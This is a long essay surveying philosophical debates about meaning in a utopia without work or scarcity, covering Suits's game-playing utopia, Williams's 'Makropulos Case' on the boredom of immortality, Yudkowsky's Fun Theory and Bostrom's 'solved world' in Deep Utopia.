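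Yorke considers whether utopians might handicap themselves, for example by asking their machines to make them forget what they had read about chess, but suspects this would be a kind of self-harm. They could instead agree not to consult the machines. Such a rule would be ordinary on Suits's definition, since every game has rules against some efficient means of reaching its goal.

Danaher does not find Suits's world as alien as Yorke does. He suggests that very rich people already come close to living without material scarcity, so we can look at them to see what it would be like. He is more worried that people would never stop feeling needs. Once they had food and shelter, they might pursue status with the same urgency, and then their lives would not consist of games.

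Rust answers both halves of the dilemma with what Suits called open games. A closed game, such as a race, ends when somebody reaches the goal. In an open game, the players act to keep the game going, as children do in a make-believe that lasts all summer. On Rust's account, they can also change the rules while playing. People already play open games, so we can understand a life that contains them, and they can keep producing new situations. Rust's example is from *The Good Place*, a television comedy about the afterlife. After thousands of years of closed pastimes, one character joins the supernatural architects who design activities for everyone else.

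This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can understand utopian games, but a weaker one to the question of whether they would be enough. Another critic, Steffen Borge, accepts that the games are intelligible but doubts that they would hold our interest. Rust disagrees, but nobody has played any game for a thousand years, and the example of a fictional television character cannot show whether a real person would stay interested. The first half of the dilemma is also much less threatening for lives of ordinary length, since many people have played chess for fifty years without exhausting it. Rust finds nothing to suggest that Suits's utopians live for ever apart from the phrase about an endless summer.

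Suits may not need to describe the games at all. Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort, in *Utopia and the meaning of life*, read his Utopia as a tool for thinking. On this reading, we only have to understand making an effort for its own sake, as any amateur golfer does. Yorke's position is fairly close to this. He thinks the idea of Utopia is mainly useful as a guide to designing better games now, ones that develop abilities people seldom use elsewhere in their lives.

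In *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism*, Antunes (2026) argues that Suits's accounts of games and Utopia are both formalist, which may limit how well they apply to societies that differ from one another. The criticism seems fair. Someone who plays golf on Saturdays may value the walk and the friends she plays with as much as the obstacles. Suits can leave out the walk and the friends when he defines a game, but not when he describes an ideal life. A world where everyone played alone against a computer and a world where villages held tournaments and argued about them all winter would both contain plenty of games in Suits's sense, but few people would think them equally good.

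### A cure that nobody needs

Hurka argues that even the best game lacks a value that useful work can have, because achieving a goal is worth more when the goal is good. He compares winning a high-level chess tournament with an equally complex and difficult political campaign that frees a nation from oppression. The campaign obviously does more good, but Hurka thinks it is also a better activity in itself. He therefore thinks we should admire Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, less than Nelson Mandela. He also borrows an example from Derek Parfit about a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of his efforts, even after his death, his life and work were better than if the city had been destroyed.

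In Suits's Utopia, people could play at medicine by learning everything that doctors learn now. But a machine could cure the same disease at the push of a button, so nobody could have the satisfaction of curing a patient who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka concludes that Utopia's perfection would exclude this good. He compares this with Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain.

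Admiration for Mandela may be a poor test, since it is mixed with gratitude and respect for what he suffered. A clearer case is two equally able researchers who each spend ten years developing a vaccine. One vaccine saves a million children. The other works just as well but is ready a week later, and nobody uses it. Most people would say the second researcher had missed out on more than fame. If they are right, an achievement that changes nothing outside itself is worth less to the person who achieves it, even when it was just as hard.

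But Hurka describes the missing good as producing something "that would not otherwise exist", and few people today meet that standard. If the first researcher had never been born, the second vaccine would have saved nearly all the same children. Most doctors and teachers are also replaceable, because somebody else would have taken the job. If they still achieve something by helping people, perhaps it is enough that the help came from their own effort. A utopian doctor who treated a willing patient by hand could then have this good too. But her patient, who could have pressed the button, would have to stay ill for longer, mainly for her benefit.

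Hurka says that, despite the loss, such a world might still be better on balance than any world in which people's efforts are useful. The example of medicine supports him. Doctors could regain the achievement of curing people who need them only if somebody fell ill, and a doctor who wanted that would no longer have her patients' interests at heart.

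## Endless life and the supply of new experiences

Suits's Grasshopper feared that an endless summer would be endlessly boring. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that any endless human life would be boring, however people spent it. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its example from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos was 42 when her father gave her an elixir that stopped her ageing. At 342, she has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. A young woman destroys the formula while several older men protest.

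### Reasons to go on living

People want most things on the assumption that they will be alive. A woman may want a tooth filled if she is going to live, but she doesn't stay alive in order to have it filled. She may also want to finish a book or see her daughter grow up, and these desires give her a reason to stay alive. Williams called them *categorical desires*, and he thought that Elina had run out of them.

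The American philosopher John Martin Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, a Polish translation of his 1994 article "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", sets out two conditions that Williams thought an endless life must meet if someone is to have reason to want it. The person living in the distant future must really be her, not just somebody very like her. That life must also appeal to her, given the aims she has now. Williams thought this led to a dilemma:

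- If her character stays the same, then sooner or later everything that could happen to someone like her and mean anything to her will have happened. After that she will be bored.
- If her character changes enough for new things to keep mattering to her, it is unclear why she should want that future now.

Suppose a woman lives for music and her children. She learns that in nine hundred years she will care nothing for either and will spend her days happily breeding beetles. She may believe that the beetle-breeder will be her, yet feel as if she had heard that a stranger was going to have a pleasant time. In his point about changing characters, Williams asks whether her present aims give her any way of judging the later life. His point is more modest than the claim, which people often make, that such a survivor would no longer be the same person.

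Ordinary lives already contain changes of this size. A boy of six who wants only to drive trains may be a contented accountant at fifty, and nobody thinks he was foolish to want to grow up. His interests changed gradually, and each new one made some sense in light of those before it. If the musician became interested in beetles in the same way, by writing music about insects and then wanting to know more about them, her future would seem much less like a stranger's.

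Williams claimed that creatures like us would inevitably grow bored with an endless life, and he rejected the suggestion that Elina had merely been unlucky in her temperament or her society. But Elina is fictional, so her case can only illustrate his claim. The argument for it depends on whether a person with a fixed character must run out of things to care about.

### Pleasures that people want again

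Fischer thinks Williams's conclusion seems plausible partly because people think of the wrong pleasures. Someone who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney in California solely to prove she can. She may be proud and deeply satisfied at the top, but never want to climb a mountain again. Fischer calls such pleasures self-exhausting. He thinks many pleasures are like this, especially those of beating other people, such as winning a race or a prize. But other pleasures are repeatable. People who enjoy sex, good food and wine, or beautiful music are often fully satisfied at the time and still want more later.

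He also objects that Williams kept looking for one activity that could absorb a person for ever. Almost anything would become tedious if done without a break, but an endless life could include friendship, family, study, art and sport, just as a good ordinary life does. Williams considered a life of intellectual inquiry, but objected that someone who lost herself in thought for ever would have lost her self. Fischer answers that being lost in thought means thinking about something other than oneself. The thinker still has the thoughts, and can look forward to having more.

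Williams demanded of an endless life something that would make boredom unthinkable. Burley (2009) restates Fischer's objection that this is too strict, because nobody demands it of a finite life. Most people have dull years, and some have painful ones, without concluding that they would have been better off dead. A. G. Gorman offers a reading of Williams that avoids this objection, but concludes that even the best version of Williams's argument supports a weaker claim, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, though nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

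How much that matters depends on whether people can choose to die. Accepting a life that could never end would be an enormous gamble, but Elina could stop taking the elixir. Anyone in her position only has to decide whether the next few centuries are worth living, and can decide again when they are over.

Fischer's reply has a gap. People may want repeatable pleasures only if they are going to be alive anyway, as with the filled tooth. In that case, he has shown that an endless life could be pleasant, but not that anyone would have a reason to continue it. A defender of Fischer could reply that people in their eighties who have finished their life's work but still want another spring in the garden seem to have a reason to go on living.

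Other people may be a more lasting source of such reasons. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish desires about one's own experiences from desires about somebody else's. A man may want to enjoy a cookie himself or want his daughter to enjoy one. Desires for other people's good are probably harder to use up, since a great-great-grandmother who wants her family to flourish has new people to care about in every generation. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) lists love and friendship among the desires that philosophers have thought inexhaustible, along with self-improvement and the pursuit of knowledge. Its example is a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, a task that is hard to imagine ever finishing.

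### Learning uses up fun

The scientist's prospects depend on the supply of novelty, meaning experience that differs in kind from what a person has already had. Yudkowsky considers whether that supply could run out in *Complex Novelty* (2008), which opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character called Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Earlier he proved new results in group theory, wrote over three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets, and studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. His "exoself", which controls his motives, gives him each new vocation, which seems completely absorbing while it lasts.

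Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. He can imagine carving one table leg if he learned something from it, but Peer learns nothing new from the 162,329th. He worries more generally that learning is fun but "uses up fun". Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave almost everything else in place. A second cube may still be difficult, but she has already had that idea. She would probably learn nothing as fundamental even from a four-dimensional cube. Clever people learn faster, so they should run out of things to learn sooner. This seems to imply that Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge.

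Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee gets no fun from the cube because it can't understand the puzzle. For any mind, the problems worth doing are neither trivial nor impossible. As a person learns, some problems become too easy, while others that were once impossible become merely very hard. Inventing group theory, for example, is easier for someone who has already solved the cube. If minds can also become more intelligent, the range of worthwhile problems grows with them. Yudkowsky suggests that even if the number of these problems grew only with the square of a mind's size, so that doubling the mind quadrupled the number, there would be far more than anyone could get through before moving on.

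Yudkowsky looks for support in the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. When he wrote, mathematicians had proved the answers for one to four states, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. No single program can work out the answer for every number of states, and he thinks this suggests that larger machines keep behaving in new ways that no summary of the smaller ones would reveal. He calls the argument suggestive rather than conclusive. He also admits that studying slightly larger machines until the end of time may not sound like an exciting life, so the supply of new truths could be endless without those truths being interesting.

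Growth avoids the boredom of a fixed character by changing the character, which is the other half of Williams's dilemma. Yudkowsky sees a drawback here too, since a growing mind has to leave each level after exploring only a tiny part of it. But growth of this kind would give a person reasons for each change, as when the cube leads someone to group theory. Peer has no such reasons, because his exoself assigns his vocations at random. Nothing about composing operas leads him to carpentry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Peer therefore need not have exhausted everything better before he started on table legs, and Egan's passage supports this reading. Peer's case is thus weak evidence that novelty runs out, though it does illustrate a future that someone might have no reason to look forward to.

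Another reader raised a harder problem. If people could copy insights directly from one mind to another, only discoveries that were new to everyone would take real effort, and there might not be enough of those for a large population. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggested that people with very long lives might choose to spread out their discoveries. Ignorance could become scarce, so they might save a mystery for a special occasion, like a bottle of rare vintage champagne.

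Rationing would make a limited supply last longer, but it would still run out. Forgetting could renew it. 1000-Word Philosophy describes the proposal that immortal people might "recycle" their categorical desires once they no longer remembered satisfying them. Many readers already reread detective novels once they have forgotten who the murderer was. A reader loses little by forgetting a novel, but a woman who forgot her life's work in order to do it again would lose much of what made her the person who did it. She might also doubt that repeating it was worth more than Peer carving another table leg.

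### Boredom and boringness

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines people who can alter their own minds precisely. According to the writer Calum Chace, Bostrom thinks such people could remove the feeling of boredom but not boringness, which is a fact about a life however the person feels about it. Bostrom's example is Peer, who is not at all bored but whose life is very boring.

The distinction shows how much of Williams's argument still holds if technology can change how people feel. Elina could take a drug for her indifference. She could even acquire new categorical desires, like Peer, who badly wants to make his two hundred thousandth table leg and so has a reason to be alive tomorrow. A hedonist would say that nothing is wrong with Peer's life. If something is, the problem is what he does, as Wolf thought it was for Taylor's happy Sisyphus.

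Peer is an imperfect example of boringness, because he is already overdue for his next vocation. His life of algebra, opera, neuroscience and carpentry is, as a whole, more varied than almost anybody's. To make his point, Bostrom needs a Peer who carves table legs for ever and never tires of them.

Repetition alone does not make a life boring. Yudkowsky notes in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that people don't mind obeying the same laws of physics every day, but they would mind playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time, even if the colours changed slightly with each attempt. Whether an experience counts as a repeat therefore depends on which differences matter.

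Bostrom relies on differences of this sort when he describes a society that can't develop any further. In a passage quoted in a review of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he says we should picture a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules, rather than monotony. Whether that would be boring depends on the patterns. Chess also has fixed rules, yet a new game can contain an idea that neither player has met before. But a kaleidoscope that only changed its colours would be no better than the repainted video game. The review also reports Bostrom's suggestion that people who ran out of art could alter their standards of what is interesting, so that they noticed finer distinctions. With enough alteration, however, they would become like Peer, fascinated by the grain of each table leg.

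### The two-thousandth cup of tea

Bostrom also asks whether a good life needs a constant supply of interesting things. The review quotes his comparison of Shakespeare with a cup of tea. A few decades of study might permanently exhaust the interest a person can get from Shakespeare, but tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, which someone drinks on her two-hundredth birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier.

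A toy model shows how small repeatable pleasures could add up to more than a great one. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the first time a woman grasps some deep truth is worth 100, and each time she returns to it is worth half as much as the time before. Her total is

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + …

which gets closer and closer to 200 but never passes it. After ten occasions it has already reached 199.8. A cup of tea is worth only 0.1, but every cup is worth the same. After 2,000 cups the tea has also given her 200, and the next cup takes it past anything the insight can ever provide. At two cups a day, that takes less than three years. By her 162,330th cup, the tea has given her more than 16,000.

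The result depends heavily on the assumption that tea never loses value. If each cup were worth 0.1 per cent less than the last, the total value of all the tea she could ever drink would be no more than 100. In the model, she also has only one insight. If she had a new one of the same size at least every thousand days, and went back to each often enough, the value of her insights would keep pace with that of two cups a day. Yudkowsky thinks a growing mind could keep finding new insights. If she ever stopped finding them, though, the total value of the tea would eventually exceed that of all her insights.

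The model also assumes that tea and insight can be measured on the same scale of value, and that a life is worth the sum of its moments. Bentham's critics used the same kind of addition against him in the example of the long-lived oyster. A follower of Mill could deny that any amount of tea outweighs the insight.

Someone who values novelty for itself has a further reason to reject the model. She thinks a life is better for containing different kinds of experience, so the first cup of tea adds something and the two-thousandth adds nothing. She can grant that the drinker enjoys both equally, because her claim is about what makes the life better, not how enjoyable each cup is. Surprise alone would not satisfy her, since a football score can surprise a supporter who has watched a thousand matches without giving him a new kind of experience. She can also object that if good moments added up,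 the best future might be one excellent experience repeated as often as possible.

But she would find it hard to treat novelty as what matters most, because people already experience much less of it as they grow older. Bostrom tells his students that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to them as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby encounters new kinds of things every week, whereas a person of fifty may go a year without encountering any. If novelty provided most of the value in a life, people's best years would end before they could read. Few people of fifty believe that. They have lost novelty, but they understand much more than they did at one and have friends they have known for thirty years.

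## Yudkowsky's Fun Theory: surprise, challenge and running one's own life

Yudkowsky's essay on novelty is part of Fun Theory, a series he published in December 2008 and January 2009. He was trying to describe a world without great evils where people would still want to live. The *Fun Theory* page on LessWrong, the website that hosts the essays, quotes his reasons. Orwell and other critics had pointed out that authors could not imagine an attractive utopia, and Yudkowsky thought people might lose the motivation to work for a better future if nobody could picture living in it. He also wanted to answer opponents of longer lives who treat endless boredom as a decisive objection.

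He condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for novelists and futurists. The first law is to picture a typical day for someone who has had time to get used to utopia, since the endless rest that appeals to overworked people might not be much fun after two months.

### Better work instead of no work

In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people should aim to replace low-quality work with high-quality work, not to get rid of work. He starts from the prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games to avoid boredom. Games contain difficult tasks, so somebody will write programs to help players who get stuck. It would be simpler to make the games easy, but the easiest game is a screen that displays "YOU WIN" for ever, and nobody wants that.

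He makes an exception for goals that matter more than the effort of reaching them. Suppose a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and has learned a great deal and made good friends while doing it. If an alien then offers her a cure for thirty dollars, she should buy it, because one patient's suffering outweighs any fun she might have solving the problem. Hurka's discussion of medicine in Suits's Utopia led to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky adds that such goals cannot give life meaning in the long run, because once people achieve them, there is nothing left to do. A lasting source of meaning has to be good to pursue as well as to complete.

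His example is a race. He thinks it matters that the other runners are real, that nobody has arranged who will win, and that each runner relies on their own skill and willpower. Suits would have called this a good game, but Yudkowsky wants more than games. He thinks playing one great video game after another would not make a life story, because no game would have consequences outside itself.

It is less clear what would have lasting consequences in a world where nobody needs rescuing. Yudkowsky suggests that people could still care about their friends, the truth and common projects, and he reminds novelists that characters can always make things difficult for each other. Two sisters who run a village theatre and disagree about what to stage have a hard problem that may last for decades. A machine could hardly solve it for them without taking control of the theatre or of the sisters themselves.

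### An easy way round

Yudkowsky also thinks a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way round it, even to someone who refuses to take the easy way. Suppose a woman sailing alone across the Atlantic had a button on her wrist that would put her ashore at once. In every storm she would have to decide again not to press it, and she might start to wonder why she was putting up with the cold.

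The problem is worse when the easy way out is also dangerous, such as a drug so pleasant that nobody who tries it ever stops. A person who lives with such a temptation must resist it every time. If she had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in each year, her risk would be about 8 per cent over eighty years and 33 per cent over four hundred. Yudkowsky proposes making options harder to reach the more dangerous they are. He hopes that by the time people can build a gun for themselves, they will understand what happens when they pull the trigger.

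The claim about refused shortcuts is too general. Scott Alexander points out in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* that people can already take a helicopter to the top of Everest, and everyone regards this as cheating. Newspapers print crossword answers, and solvers avoid looking at them. A shortcut probably does more harm when the challenge was a means to something else. Someone learning Portuguese to talk to his neighbours may well give up if he gets an earpiece that translates perfectly, but someone who loves the language will carry on.

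### The walkthrough

Yudkowsky once played a computer game that showed him from the start every ability his character could later acquire. In "Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises", a 2009 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that this was a mistake because he got all the good news at once and then had to wait for the abilities. He expected people to get more pleasure from a surprise than from the same gift announced in advance, though he admitted he could not think of a good experiment to support this.

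He then compared two worlds in which people gain new abilities as they grow older. In one, everybody discusses these abilities openly. In the other, older people refuse to talk about certain aspects of growing up, so the young have to wait and find out. Yudkowsky felt the second world would give him a stronger will to live, because he would want to see what happened next. He thought a "walkthrough", the gamers' term for a complete guide to a game, would be one of the worst gifts a great mind could give a small one.

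Several readers objected in the comments, including a game designer and a game developer. Players who cannot foresee the results of their choices make bad ones and regret them, and one commenter compared this to attending college without being allowed to see the graduation requirements. Yudkowsky replied that full information made up for another fault in these games, which offered only one way of doing things and many irreversible choices. He said a better game would give players several routes to their goals, and could then surprise them without ruining their plans.

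Some psychological research supports his view. Psychology of Games' *The Pleasure Paradox of Big Buffs* (2018) describes research on why people usually try to reduce uncertainty, yet tend to find things boring once they understand them. But people also enjoy looking forward to things. A family that books a July holiday in January may enjoy planning it for six months, and would lose that pleasure if someone surprised them with the trip.

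### How much surprise a contest contains

In *Suspense and Surprise*, the economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) define surprise as the distance between a person's current belief and her belief a moment ago. Suspense is greater when her next belief could vary more. Supporters feel suspense just before a penalty kick in the last minute of a level football match because their beliefs about the result are about to change sharply in one direction or the other. They feel surprise when the ball goes in or the goalkeeper saves it.

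We can use this definition to work out how much surprise to expect from a contest between two sides. Suppose a spectator thinks that the home team will win with probability *p*. If it wins, her belief rises from *p* to 1, a change of 1 − *p*. If it loses, her belief falls from *p* to 0, a change of *p*. Weighting each change by its probability gives

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The expected change peaks at 0.50 when the odds are even and is only 0.02 when one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning.

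Alexander imagines a future in which weightlifting has lost its surprise. Scientists understand the genetics of strength completely and have found the perfect training programme for each body, so a computer can predict without error how much anybody will lift after a year or two. A few people with the best genes compete to follow their programmes most closely. One misses a session for his mother's funeral and loses his chance of winning, and another wins. For a spectator who has seen the computer's prediction, *p* is either 0 or 1, so the expected surprise is zero.

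Alexander thinks team sports would keep more of their surprise. A computer might give one baseball team only a 78.6 per cent chance of winning, because it could not predict random gusts of wind. The expected surprise would then be 0.34, about two-thirds of that in an even match.

In both sports, the forecast makes the surprise come earlier. A supporter who thinks two weightlifters are evenly matched is surprised when the computer publishes its prediction, not when they lift. The lifters' efforts still matter, because the computer only predicts what a man will lift if he follows his programme. The one who went to the funeral lost because he didn't follow his. The winner has still achieved something difficult, even if it is dull to watch.

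Organisers can increase surprise without hiding anything. A single game between equal teams has an expected surprise of 0.50. In a best-of-three series between the same teams, the first game moves a spectator's estimate of either team's chance of winning the series by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75 or 0.25. The second game moves it by another 0.25, either settling the series or levelling it. Half the time there is a third game, which moves it by 0.50, so the expected total is 0.75. Ely and his colleagues apply similar reasoning to crime novels in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015), arguing that twists should become rarer but more dramatic as the book goes on. But if readers already know the murderer, or spectators already know the winner, no arrangement of twists or games will change their minds about it.

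The model also raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky, who wants surprises to be pleasant. If a student thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of passing an exam, she expects a 70 per cent chance of a small pleasant surprise and a 30 per cent chance of a larger nasty one, which cancel out on average. Someone with sensible beliefs cannot expect her hopes to rise on balance, because she would already have raised them. But she can be sure something good is coming without knowing what, like a child on the night before her birthday. Yudkowsky's hopes for the future have to be vague in this way.

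### Is surprise good in itself?

Surprise as the economists measure it does not seem to have final value. A machine that tossed a fair coin every second would produce as much surprise per toss as an even football match, but nobody would think that watching it made a person's life better. A house fire is also surprising, and the surprise does nothing to make up for the damage. If surprise matters, it must be because of the excitement or learning that comes with it, or because it is part of something else that is good.

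Research on entertainment mostly concerns excitement. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the economists' definition of suspense with a task based on blackjack, and found that the definition helped to explain what participants felt. Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, analysed 2.8 million matches of League of Legends, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about half an hour. They estimated each team's chance of winning at every minute of each match, then checked whether the players went on to another match.

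Players were more likely to continue after matches with more suspense, especially if they had lost, but less likely after matches with more surprise. Winners were most likely to continue when their chance of victory at the start had been 57 per cent. Players whose chances had been high throughout were less likely to continue, whether they won or lost. This fits Yudkowsky's view that making a game easier does not always improve it.

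Two of the researchers worked for Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, and a game company has good reason to care whether people keep playing. But people who keep playing aren't necessarily enjoying themselves, still less living well. Similarly, a commenter quoted on Astral Codex Ten says volatile relationships can hold people because the good times are unpredictable, even when they would be happier in steadier ones.

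We can also imagine removing surprise but keeping its effects. Suppose a football fan already knows the score of a recorded match but takes a drug that makes him as excited as if he didn't. Many people would think he had missed something. A plausible explanation is that his excitement doesn't fit his situation, because he already knows the result he is on edge about. If so, uncertainty is like difficulty in Bradford's account of achievement, where difficulty is part of something good but need not be good on its own.

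Learning depends less on surprise than one might expect. Someone who works through the proof of a famous theorem already knows the theorem is true, but she learns why and may enjoy every step. One of Yudkowsky's readers described having this kind of fun with theorems he could have looked up.

### Keeping secrets

If surprise is worth protecting, people may have to keep some facts from one another, though this need not involve deception. A woman who has recorded a match can ask her friends not to tell her the score. The older people in Yudkowsky's second world don't lie either, since the young know their elders are withholding something. But the young have not agreed to this, and some of them need the information. A girl who plans to train for ten years as a singer would want to know whether growing up will change her voice.

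If the organisers of a weightlifting contest already had the computer's prediction and told the crowd that anyone could win, they would be deceiving the crowd. Its excitement would depend on a false belief, as the happiness of Nozick's painter did. The organisers could avoid this by agreeing with the lifters never to run the program, so that nobody knew the result. Alexander considers a more drastic answer, where people who regret knowing something move to a zone in which the authorities erase it from their minds. They would consent beforehand, but once inside they could not reconsider, because they would not know what they had given up.

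### A machine that hands out $250

Yudkowsky wants people to be surprised and to live by their own strength. He notes that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas people in fictional utopias press buttons that do increasingly incomprehensible things for them. He would rather ask what people could do for themselves, with their own minds and bodies or with tools they know how to build.

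In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes two ways help can weaken people. If they believe help will always come, they may stop making an effort, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Help can also be so thorough that their choices make no difference to the outcome. Lying to people about how much help they will get might solve the first problem, but he rules this out because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

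He illustrates the second problem with a powerful machine designed to ensure that a woman makes at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. Her total doesn't depend on how hard she works, even though she earned nearly all of it, because the machine would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. Yudkowsky compares this with a machine that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. The second machine gives her far more money but interferes less with her life, because every dollar she earns adds to her total.

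| What she earns | Total with a top-up to $1,000,000 | Total with a flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Yudkowsky argues that a machine able to predict her would also have predicted whether she would stop working, and paid her accordingly. How the machine sets the payment therefore matters, not just the amount. This is his answer to the objection that, once the machine has paid her $250 and left, she will end up with only $250 if she stops working.

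The example applies directly to material security. If a state tops up every income to a fixed level, people below that level have no financial reason to earn more. If it instead pays everyone the same amount, they keep the full benefit of whatever they earn, so they can have a guaranteed living and still see their own efforts make a difference. Even under the top-up, a woman who earns two million keeps control of her income because the machine intervenes only below one million, and a lower guaranteed level would leave her to decide more of her life.

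Yudkowsky takes his own solution from the law. Courts follow earlier decisions even when a judge could improve on them, so that people can predict the law and plan around it. In the same way, he suggests, a benevolent power could give people a world with better rules and then leave them alone. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity works the same way for everyone and people have learned to use it. Under the better rules, a careless person might still burn a hand on a stove, but looking away for two seconds would not put him in a wheelchair for life.

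One reader doubted that this was possible, because rules that produced such gentle results might have to be so complicated that they amounted to an intelligence watching over each person. For example, a floor that softened a child's fall but not a plate's would have to distinguish between them. Yudkowsky admits that stable rules may not be the best form of help, but offers them as a standard that any alternative ought to match.

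### The trouble with the Culture

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky considers the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels that is probably the most admired utopia in science fiction. The Culture is so rich that it has no use for money. Its citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and cities. Banks writes that the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from its own resources is "the urge not to feel useless". It meets this desire by intervening in less advanced civilisations to improve them.

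Yudkowsky thinks life in the Culture lacks challenge, because anyone who wants something can ask a Mind for it. But he objects mainly to the Minds' presence. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children and leaves them with little to do. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around to take over as main character.

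He also does not think good works can justify the citizens' lives, since the Minds could do them better and faster, and would eventually run out of people to rescue. He proposes that people should grow more intelligent over time and decide for themselves what sort of minds to create. If they need a superintelligence before then, he would prefer one that is not conscious and does not compete with them. The alternative would be to change people's emotions so that they did not mind having superiors.

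One of his readers objected that the Culture needs its Minds to protect it from anyone who would seize power. Another pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, some will want to do it at once and will then overshadow everyone else.

Yudkowsky's question also combines two things that people might dislike, being less able than others and being unnecessary. Most people already live with being less able. A second violinist in an amateur orchestra knows that thousands of people play better than she does, but the orchestra still needs her. She would find it harder if the orchestra no longer needed any of its players. Banks's citizens suffer from feeling useless, and they could feel just as useless among machines that were not conscious.

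### People who want to know

Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, objected that Yudkowsky's 31 laws would not suit everyone. The law that future improvements should come as surprises horrified her, and she asked whether anyone would stop her from planning a predictable future for herself. She also disliked the idea of having to live by her own strength. She enjoys playing the flute, but if she had to whittle one first, she would play again only if she became extremely bored. She pointed out that hunter-gatherers also ate food others had gathered and listened to music others played.

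Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Yudkowsky meant the laws to train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, not to give a machine rules to enforce. He added that any short list of laws would leave problems of its own. This answers the charge that Yudkowsky would force surprises on people, but not Alicorn's point that people differ in how much surprise and difficulty they want. Will Sawin suggested adapting the rules to each person, so that someone who loved the flute would start with one and earn her other rewards by playing it. But somebody would then have to manage her life individually, and Yudkowsky introduced stable rules to avoid that.

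People could instead sort themselves into different communities, as in Nozick's framework for utopia. Alicorn could live where everyone discusses the future openly, and Yudkowsky where the old keep their secrets. But each community would then give people in the other an easy way out. If Yudkowsky is right about shortcuts, a man struggling to whittle a flute would find the work less real because he knew Alicorn's neighbours were giving flutes away.

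Closing the border would not help much either. Alicorn writes that she would resent a machine that could get her out of trouble and chose not to, just as she resented pointless exercises at school. Knowing that somebody had chosen her difficulties might make them feel as artificial to her as any shortcut would. Similarly, a walker who had to cross a mountain because a company had closed the railway for the good of her character would probably spend much of the climb thinking about the company, which she would not do if there had never been a railway.

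## Bostrom's solved world: purpose when no effort is needed

Suits imagined a world where no one needs to work and concluded that people would have only games left. Nick Bostrom (2024) goes further in *Deep Utopia*, supposing that people develop superintelligent machines safely and use them well. Human labour becomes obsolete, no practical purpose requires any human effort, and people can change human nature as they please. Bostrom calls this a "solved world" and asks what would give life meaning there.

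Bostrom's solved world is a supposition, not a forecast. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he named several problems that people would have to overcome first, such as getting machines to do what they want and stopping people from using them to oppress one another. He sets these problems aside in the book to ask what would come afterwards. He thinks superintelligence is the most likely route to a solved world, but that with unlimited time people could reach much the same position by writing ordinary software for one task after another. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) reports that Bostrom compares the exercise to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions let people study the basic parts of their values.

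### From more milk to a plastic world

Greenberg had heard an unverified story about a tribe who believe the afterlife is like ordinary life except that the cows give more milk. Bostrom replied that people in that afterlife might dream of another with sweeter fruit and softer beds. Anyone who kept adding improvements would eventually reach a solved world, and we can get there in four steps.

In Bostrom's solved world, nobody needs to work for a living, which he considers a relatively superficial problem. His answer, as Hammerton describes it, is a culture that teaches people to use their leisure well, with hobbies, nature, conversation and the arts. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes a similar and common response, that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in his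 review *Deep Utopia* (2024), notes Bostrom's point that children and retired people already live without jobs and nobody regards this as a failure, though somebody in 1800 might have struggled to imagine that much leisure.

Next, scarcity ends, though some wishes remain unsatisfied. Two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world cannot both have it, however rich they become. But Bostrom points out that wanting more would not give the disappointed billionaire a reason to get a job, because machines would do any job better and more cheaply, so nobody would pay him.

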